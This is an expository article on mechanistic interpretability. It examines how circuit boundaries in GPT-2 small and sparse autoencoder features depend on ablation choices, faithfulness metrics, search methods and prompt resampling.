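# How well defined are circuits in language models? Sensitivity of circuit boundaries and sparse autoencoder features that mix concepts

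## Circuits, ablations and sparse autoencoder features

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. In language models, much of this work studies circuits and features. A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. A feature is a unit that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns from the model's internal activity. Researchers hope each feature will represent one recognisable concept. Many recent circuits are made up of features. Researchers use both circuits and features to make causal claims. They alter a part of the model, measure how the output changes, and conclude that the part does a certain job. This conclusion is less reliable if the part is poorly defined.

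A common test case is the indirect object task. A model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose it for *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. They studied it in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that much of the circuit literature still relies on.

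They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token (a word or word fragment) before it converts scores into probabilities. The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so zero means even odds. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other words can also follow "to", which the logit difference leaves out by comparing only the two names.

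### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one long vector of numbers for each token in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Two kinds of component read from it and add their results back. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another, while MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks) transform the information at a single position. So in the example, only an attention head can carry "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end.

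Since every component adds its output and none overwrites the stream, the stream after layer $L$ is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the tokens, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of all the heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. (A rescaling step before each component makes this slightly more complicated.) The output of a head in layer 2 is still available to a head in layer 9, so it is natural to draw the model as a graph in which each component is a node with an edge to every later component.

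GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges between them. The number is so large partly because each head has three inputs (queries, keys and values), and an edge into each counts separately. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from there.

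A circuit is a subset of this graph's nodes or edges that together produce the behaviour. The circuit boundary separates what the analyst keeps from what the analyst leaves out. Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 heads for the indirect object task. Other analyses use single neurons or sparse autoencoder features as the nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow in three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. They then choose how finely to divide the graph, and finally remove whatever they can without spoiling the model's score on the metric. The analyst makes the choices in the first two steps before any experiment begins.

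### Ablation and causal effect

Removing a component from a transformer means replacing its output with some other value, because later components take that output as input. This is called ablation, and three replacements are common.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues tried it and got noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a kind of constant, so zeroing removes that constant along with the information.

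Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what is ablated. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, of the form "When A and B went to the store, C gave a drink to". Their average keeps the information that a name belongs at a given point, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice. If they had averaged over ordinary task prompts, in which a name always repeats, the information about repetition would have survived the ablation.

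Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value the same component takes on one other prompt. Papers also call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. The other prompt is usually a corrupted input, a version of the original that changes the behaviour under study and as little else as possible. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", after which "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method, arguing that zeros and averages push the model into internal states it would never otherwise reach. A resampled value is at least one the component actually produces, but it also carries information from the other prompt, so the head now behaves as if Sally were handing over the drink.

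With a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x_{\text{corr}}$, the causal effect of a component or edge $e$ is

$$S(e) = Y\big(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

where $M_e$ is the value at $e$ and $Y$ is the output metric. In words, it is the metric with one value patched in from the corrupted input, minus the metric on the clean run. Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5 and it falls to 2.3 when a single head receives its corrupted value. The effect is −1.2, and the head was helping "Mary" along. A positive effect would mean that the head had been holding "Mary" back, and GPT-2 small does have such heads.

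In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measure the effect of corrupting a value in a clean run. They note that other studies do the reverse, restoring a clean value in a corrupted run. The two procedures can give scores that differ in size as well as sign. If either of two heads can produce "Mary" on its own, corrupting one of them in a clean run has no effect because the other still works, so that head scores zero. Restoring the same head in a corrupted run brings back the correct answer completely, so it gets the full score.

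### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Causal effects describe single components, whereas a whole circuit is tested for necessity and sufficiency. A circuit is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. The necessity test in particular can mislead when applied to one component at a time. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any one of the eleven MLP blocks that follow the first, but could not do it at all after losing all eleven, so the set is necessary even though no single block is.

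Faithfulness turns sufficiency into a matter of degree: how closely does the model behave as usual with everything outside the circuit ablated? In the procedure of Hanna and colleagues, the model runs on the clean prompt while each component $v$ receives

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{u \to v} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside it. The value $z'_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the corrupted prompt, and $z_u$ is its output in the current run, which may differ from its clean output because some of its own inputs were corrupted. Setting every switch to 1 gives the normal model on the clean prompt, and setting every switch to 0 gives the model on the corrupted prompt.

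To compare tasks, they normalise the result. If $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts, $b'$ its score on corrupted prompts and $m$ the score of the circuit, then normalised faithfulness is

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

If $b = 3.6$, $b' = 0.2$ and $m = 3.1$, the circuit recovers $2.9 / 3.4$, or about 0.85, of the gap between $b$ and $b'$. Hanna and colleagues aimed for the same level, with circuits containing 1 to 2% of the edges.

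The score can exceed 1. If the ablation also removes heads that were suppressing "Mary", $m$ might rise to 4.0 and the score to 1.12. Such a circuit does the task better than the model does, which makes it a worse account of the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance.

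### Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Three automatic methods recur in later work.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the value on the edge with the corrupted one, and measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently removes the edge. A higher $\tau$ leaves a smaller circuit, and nothing in the model determines the correct $\tau$. On a task of completing a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found.

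Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC is sensitive to how it is run. In one case, the order in which it tried the edges affected the results. They also tested it on two tiny transformers, each built to execute a known algorithm, so the correct circuit was clear. ACDC did poorly on both when it used corrupted activations, but it recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold above zero when it used zeros instead.

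Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids running the model once per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching every edge at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

that is, the change in the value on the edge times the gradient of the loss $L$ at the point where the edge arrives. (The loss is simply the metric with its sign reversed.) The analyst sorts the edges by the size of this number and keeps the top $k$. The estimate treats the model as a straight line between the two values, and it can be far off. On a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with true patching scores and found a weak match, with $R^2 = 0.27$. EAP nevertheless agreed with earlier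 hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two tasks out of three.

EAP-IG, where the letters stand for integrated gradients, deals with one source of that error. If the loss happens to be flat at the clean prompt, the gradient there is close to zero and EAP scores the edge as unimportant, even when a full replacement would change the output a good deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore take the gradient at several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs and average:

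$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left( z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z') \right)$$

In this formula, $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the encoded clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is now the number of steps. Five steps were enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from EAP, although exact patching still beat both methods on some tasks. Neither gradient method tests edges in combination, so both could miss the pair of interchangeable heads described above.

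### Measuring overlap between circuits

Two searches rarely return the same edges. Researchers usually measure their agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Many papers use it to compare circuits, including *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026).

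Suppose one analysis keeps four edges (A→C, B→C, C→output and A→output) and another keeps three (A→C, C→output and B→output). They share two edges, A→C and C→output, and together contain five distinct edges, so the index is 2/5, or 0.4.

The Jaccard index is lower than the fraction of edges that two circuits of equal size share. Circuits that share half their edges score 0.33, and those that share nine in ten score 0.82. What counts as a low score also depends on size, because circuits that include more of the model overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 400 edges out of 32,491 would have about five in common, for an index of roughly 0.006, whereas two random sets that each hold 30% of all components would score about 0.18. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still be unfaithful, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour badly.

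### Superposition

Single neurons are smaller units than heads and MLP blocks, but studying them tends to disappoint because one neuron can represent several unrelated concepts. Such units are called polysemantic, while units that represent a single coherent concept are called monosemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names in one context and for dates or pieces of program code in another. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

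That paper's explanation is superposition, meaning that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if few of them are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A network can store two concepts in one number by adding 1 when the first is present and subtracting 1 when the second is. A positive number means the first, a negative number means the second, and zero means neither. This fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are present in one case in 10,000, and the readout explains about 99% of the variance of each concept. This works because the readout is nonlinear, treating positive and negative values separately. The best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance.

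Three concepts fit in a plane in the same way, along directions 120 degrees apart. When one is present at strength 1, the readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and discarding the negative values leaves the right answer. When all three are present at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, the same result as an empty input.

In superposition, there are more concept directions than neurons, so a neuron has to take part in several of them. But neurons can also respond to several concepts without superposition. If two concepts lie along perpendicular directions tilted 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition, which Barez and colleagues still class as a hypothesis in large language models.

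### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a long list, one can try to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation $h$ from one place in the model, for instance the residual stream at the second "John", and rewrites it in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a list of numbers $z$, which is several times longer than $h$ and mostly zeros. The decoder adds up the corresponding directions to produce an approximation $\hat{h}$. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one feature, which consists of a rule for when it fires (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, a bias and the function $\sigma$) and a direction it writes (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). An SAE's features make up its dictionary. Ideally, a feature for male first names would fire at the second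 "John", and so would another for names that have already occurred.

The classic training loss is

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ pushes harder. Researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry of $z$ and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature matches a concept, so researchers have to check that after training.

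The function $\sigma$ decides which features fire, given the encoder's raw scores $a = W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}$. ReLU keeps every positive score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores, with $k$ fixed in advance. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for each feature separately. On the same four scores the three rules give three different answers:

| Feature | Raw score | ReLU | TopK with k = 2 | JumpReLU (threshold) |
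|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 (0.5) |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 (0.8) |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 (0.2) |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.5) |

Under TopK, whether feature 3 fires depends on how strongly the other features respond, while under the other two rules it depends on feature 3 alone. The $\lambda$ penalty used with ReLU also makes features that should fire do so too weakly. Barez and colleagues report that ReLU with this penalty now serves mainly as a baseline. Of the large public collections, Gemma Scope (for Google's Gemma 2 models) uses JumpReLU and Llama Scope (for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) uses TopK.

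To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common, often using a language model to write the description. To test what the feature does, they ablate it by subtracting its contribution (its entry in $z$ times its direction) from the activation. Shi and colleagues stress that the network may not use a feature even if its description is accurate, so they prefer to call the units latents and keep the word feature for whatever the model itself represents.

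### Two assumptions

The phrase "the circuit" for a task implies that the behaviour has one circuit with a definite boundary. The benchmarks for the search methods rest on the same assumption. Conmy and colleagues and Syed and colleagues both graded their methods by how well they recovered circuits that people had already identified, although Syed and colleagues concede that those circuits are imperfect. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single correct circuit exists in many cases, because quite different subgraphs can pass the same tests. If they are right, changing the ablation, the prompts or the threshold may move the boundary without making any of the resulting circuits wrong.

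Labelling a feature "starts with S" assumes that it represents one concept, firing whenever that concept is present and only then, with the same effect each time. Training doesn't guarantee any of this. For example, a feature may fail to fire on a word that fits its label because a more specific feature fires instead, a failure known as absorption. Attribution graphs, which trace how the active features on one prompt contribute to later features and to the output, rely on the same assumption because their nodes are features. If a feature mixes concepts, every edge connected to it is harder to interpret.

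## Scoring one GPT-2 circuit under different ablations

Researchers have studied the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small more than any other circuit in a language model. Several groups have tested it in different ways, and their results show how much a circuit's score depends on how it is tested.

Wang and colleagues built the circuit backwards from the output, looking first for heads that write directly to the logits, then for heads that feed those heads, and so on. At each step they used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along the direct paths to a chosen receiver. All other heads keep their original outputs, so the method separates the head's direct influence on the receiver from its influence through other heads.

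They sorted the 26 heads into seven groups. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the groups work as follows:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads left at "went" |
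| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and push it down |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Good evidence supports some of these labels. When Wang and colleagues fed names to the name movers, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John", while reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77.

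If GPT-2 small finds the answer by spotting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentences mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

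### Backup heads

To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy "Mary" to the output, and the negative heads lowered the logit for "Mary" less than before.

Wang and colleagues added eight of the newly active heads to the circuit. They kept heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one copies mainly from the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for that name. A different cutoff would have changed the circuit's boundary, but they report that the exact choice makes little difference to its behavior.

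They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, and they did not know whether other models had them. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation, called self-repair, in several model families and sizes and on ordinary training text. Later components usually restore only part of what the missing head contributed, though they sometimes overshoot, and the amount varies a lot between prompts. Some of the repair comes from small sets of neurons, and some from the final normalisation step, whose scaling factor changes when a head's output is removed.

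### The original scores

Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, which gives the often-quoted faithfulness score of 87%.

Backup heads show why that number isn't enough, since a circuit can leave out half of a redundant mechanism and still score well. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. Take a set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$, remove it from both the circuit and the full model $M$, and compare the resulting logit differences $F$:

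$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this gap should be small for every $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But a greedy search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to widen the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of these sets. One of them combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

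Their minimality test checks whether any heads don't belong in the circuit. A head passes if there is some set $K$ such that, once $K$ is removed, removing the head as well changes the score. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference. For some heads, a suitable $K$ was hard to find. Two backup heads, for example, showed an effect only after the main name movers and negative heads had been removed, and each then moved the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

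Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and fewer induction and duplicate token heads. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, coming within 0.1 of the full model. The argument for the larger circuit is its completeness. It did better on random sets and whole groups of heads, but the greedy search found about equally large completeness failures in both circuits.

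### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the trouble with redundancy using two logic gates. Suppose heads A and B both feed a component C, which produces the answer "Mary". In an OR gate, C works if either head is working, as with the interchangeable heads described earlier. In an AND gate it needs both. Damaging A in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run then give different answers:

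| Test of A alone | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Damage A in a clean run | B still works, so "Mary" survives and A looks irrelevant | "Mary" is lost, so A looks essential |
| Restore A in a corrupted run | "Mary" returns, so A looks important | B is still corrupted, so nothing changes and A looks irrelevant |

Damaging components in a clean run tests whether each one is necessary, so it finds both heads of an AND gate and neither head of an OR gate. Restoring components in a corrupted run tests whether each one is sufficient, so it finds both heads of an OR gate and neither head of an AND gate. A component can easily be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse.

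Suppose a method such as ACDC prunes the OR gate one edge at a time. It cuts A→C first, and because the output doesn't change, it discards that edge permanently. It then cuts B→C. With A→C already gone, the answer disappears, so the method keeps B→C. If it had started with B→C, it would have kept A→C. The same model can therefore yield two circuits that are equally faithful and equally small but have a Jaccard index of 0. Gradient methods would drop both edges, since each scores close to zero.

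Unlike an OR gate, real backup heads compensate only partly for a removed head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier estimate that backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference, removing it would then lower the difference by only about 0.3. The head would be included in the circuit at a threshold of 0.2 but excluded at 0.5.

The two kinds of patching can also disagree when components work in sequence. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron maps the combination to "Prize". Damaging the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. Restoring just one of them recovers the completion only if it is the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already reflects the earlier steps.

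In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues looked for such gates in GPT-2 small. They ran each search method in both directions, damaging clean runs and restoring corrupted ones. They labelled an edge AND if it appeared only when damaging, OR if it appeared only when restoring, and ADDER if it appeared both ways, meaning that each such edge contributes separately to a sum.

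They then checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same component on the indirect object task. Removing one OR edge barely changed the output. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing a second ADDER edge did considerably more damage than removing one. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND gates joined heads with different functions, as expected if OR gates are backups. The sorting depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges are mislabeled.

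Searching in both directions also made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues compared 1,000-edge circuits for the indirect object task across 30 random seeds. Using both directions reduced the average difference between circuits by about 22 edges for ACDC and about 90 edges for a method that learns which edges to mask, both modest shares of the 1,000 edges.

### Rescoring published circuits

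By 2023, as Conmy and colleagues noted, projects already differed in which replacement values they used. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much this mattered for circuits that people had already published. They listed six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
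- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. (A later experiment varies seven choices across 15,840 analyses of one task.)

Miller and colleagues' main case was the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections (edges) between heads at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test is lenient because it keeps every edge between heads in the circuit, including those missing from the description. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered rose from 87% to close to 150%, so the circuit as described favours "Mary" much more strongly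 than GPT-2 small does. They found this worrying because ablating edges at specific positions best matches the original hypothesis.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, rather than only those outside the circuit, also consistently lowered the score. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the circuit gives "John" the higher probability.

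The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, and it was higher for prompts that named the giver first than for prompts that named the recipient first. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before computing a percentage. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged. For example, suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

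Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the full model's own logit difference is close to zero.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer, attention-only model. Its finders reported that it chose the right variable name 58% of the time, against 56% for the full model, when they ablated whole heads by resampling. Under edge ablation it did much better with mean values than with resampled ones, and its score dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues restricted the circuit to the token positions its finders had specified. (Later work on Pythia models returns to the difference between scoring edges and scoring whole source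 components.)

The other circuit recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. Nanda and others had published it in 2023 for Pythia 2.8B. With everything mean-ablated, the model scored roughly 33%, the same as guessing among the three sports in the prompts. The circuit scored 0% under resample ablation. The corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the resampled values push the model towards that sport.

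Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the circuit's finders, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than find the whole circuit. The 0% score is evidence that the circuit is not sufficient, but nobody had claimed it was. Ablating the circuit itself destroys performance under both mean and resample ablation, which supports the finders' proposed location.

### Statistical tests on six circuits

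A score of 87% is hard to judge without a comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced such scores with pass-or-fail statistical tests, applying three strict ones to six circuits.

The equivalence test compares the circuit and the model prompt by prompt. If the circuit is as good as the model, each should outperform the other on about half the prompts, give or take ten percentage points. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remainder's scores still carry information about the full model's scores. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing an edge from one of them. Removing a genuine circuit edge should have a larger effect than removing almost any one of the random edges.

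| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Hard-coded | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's | Hard-coded | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated string) | 2 layers | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | 4 layers | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (later years) | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

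The first two circuits come from tiny transformers whose weights a compiler generated to run a known program. Both passed all three tests, so a circuit can meet the standard, at least in a model designed to contain one. No circuit discovered in a trained model passed all three, and the two in GPT-2 small passed none. The indirect object circuit beat the full model on 24% of prompts, the best result among the four discovered circuits, and the induction circuit did so on 3%.

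Some of the passes are weaker evidence than they appear. A circuit passes the independence test when the test detects no dependence, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not measure how often it misses a real one. The induction data consisted of only 40 text sequences. The paper is also inconsistent about the Python documentation circuit. The main results list it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones.

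The indirect object and greater-than circuits failed the minimality test, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges in the first and about half in the second with little effect on faithfulness. At least under this test, the published boundaries therefore included many edges that the circuits didn't need.

The discovered circuits did much better in comparisons with random ones. Keeping either of the GPT-2 small circuits preserved the model's behaviour better than keeping a random circuit 90% of the size of the whole model. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

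Oddly, for both GPT-2 small tasks, ablating the circuit with values from corrupted prompts did more damage than ablating the entire model the same way. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues concluded that a circuit should not be judged only by the damage from removing it, particularly when the ablation uses corrupted-prompt values.

### The ablation as part of the task

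The main reply, which Miller and colleagues make themselves, is that different ablations test different things, so their scores should differ and neither circuit is wrong. Zero ablation removes even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that still works under it must include whatever works that out. Mean ablation over prompts with other names leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

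Their clearest example is the compiled model that computes the proportion of x's. One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves them intact and the circuit doesn't need the edge, but zeroing removes them, so under zero ablation it does. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampled values but graded the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires, which is why ACDC scored poorly on these models. When Miller and colleagues graded ACDC and two other methods, which they had adapted to work on edges, against the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

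This reply works well for the choice between zeros, averages and resampled values, and for the choice between damaging and restoring, but it doesn't excuse every discrepancy. Miller and colleagues think a circuit described as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges, not nodes. Researchers who average over seven prompts instead of a hundred, or take percentages before averaging, don't mean to ask a different question. The failures that Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues found occurred with one ablation per circuit, so a mismatch between ablations cannot account for them.

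If the ablation helps define the task, researchers have to agree on one to compare results. In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) wrote that circuit metrics were still "largely not standardized" and proposed a common set. MIB covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It pairs every prompt with fixed corrupted counterparts, uses resample ablation for all circuits and always measures the logit difference. Mueller and colleagues accept that the corrupted input and the metric both help define the task, so they standardised these choices without claiming that no others are correct.

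They also split faithfulness in two, because researchers had been using the word for two different goals. One score rewards circuits that do the task well, and the other rewards circuits that match the model, including the parts that work against the right answer. To stop the size threshold from deciding the result, MIB scores each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the second score is

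$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

CMD stands for circuit-model distance, and zero is best. Random circuits score about 0.7.

EAP scores much better when it searches with the same ablation as the test. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.03 when it searched with resampled values and 0.29 when it searched with averages, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues expected this because searching with resampled values is closer to the test. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the task so they could check the edges directly. On that model, searching with averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A good MIB score is therefore evidence that a method finds circuits that survive resampling, which isn't quite the same as finding the right edges.

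The benchmark's score also depends little on circuits of the size that people usually publish. The integral gives equal weight to every percentage point of the model's edges, so circuits with less than 2% of them cover only 2% of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% and everything from 2% upwards would score about 0.015, better than nearly every result in MIB's tables. Because MIB ranks search methods over many sizes, it also does not determine where the boundary of any one circuit should lie.

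MIB was the basis of a shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. The circuit half of MIB tests only whether a method finds the components that matter. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that benchmarks for explaining what those components do are still scarce, and proposes one.

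## Finding the circuit again from resampled data

The tests in the previous section score circuits that have already been found. Méloux and colleagues instead tested the search, by rerunning it on different samples of prompts and comparing the edges it returned. They treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. A different sample would have given a somewhat different circuit, so the result needs a margin of error, which circuit papers rarely report.

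### From averages to edges

The usual search measures the effect of every edge on every prompt, averages the effects over the dataset, and keeps the edges whose average is large enough. With $n$ prompts and a cutoff $t$, the circuit is

$$C = \{\, e : |\hat\mu_e| > t \,\}, \qquad \hat\mu_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i)$$

where $S(e, x_i)$ is the causal effect of edge $e$ on prompt $x_i$. The averages change gradually as the prompts change, but the last step is all or nothing. Suppose the cutoff is 0.100 and a model has six edges with these average effects:

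| Edge | Original data | Resample 1 | Resample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.310 | 0.290 |
| C | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| D | 0.102 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| E | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.099 |
| F | 0.095 | 0.094 | 0.104 |
| Circuit | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, E | A, B, C, F |

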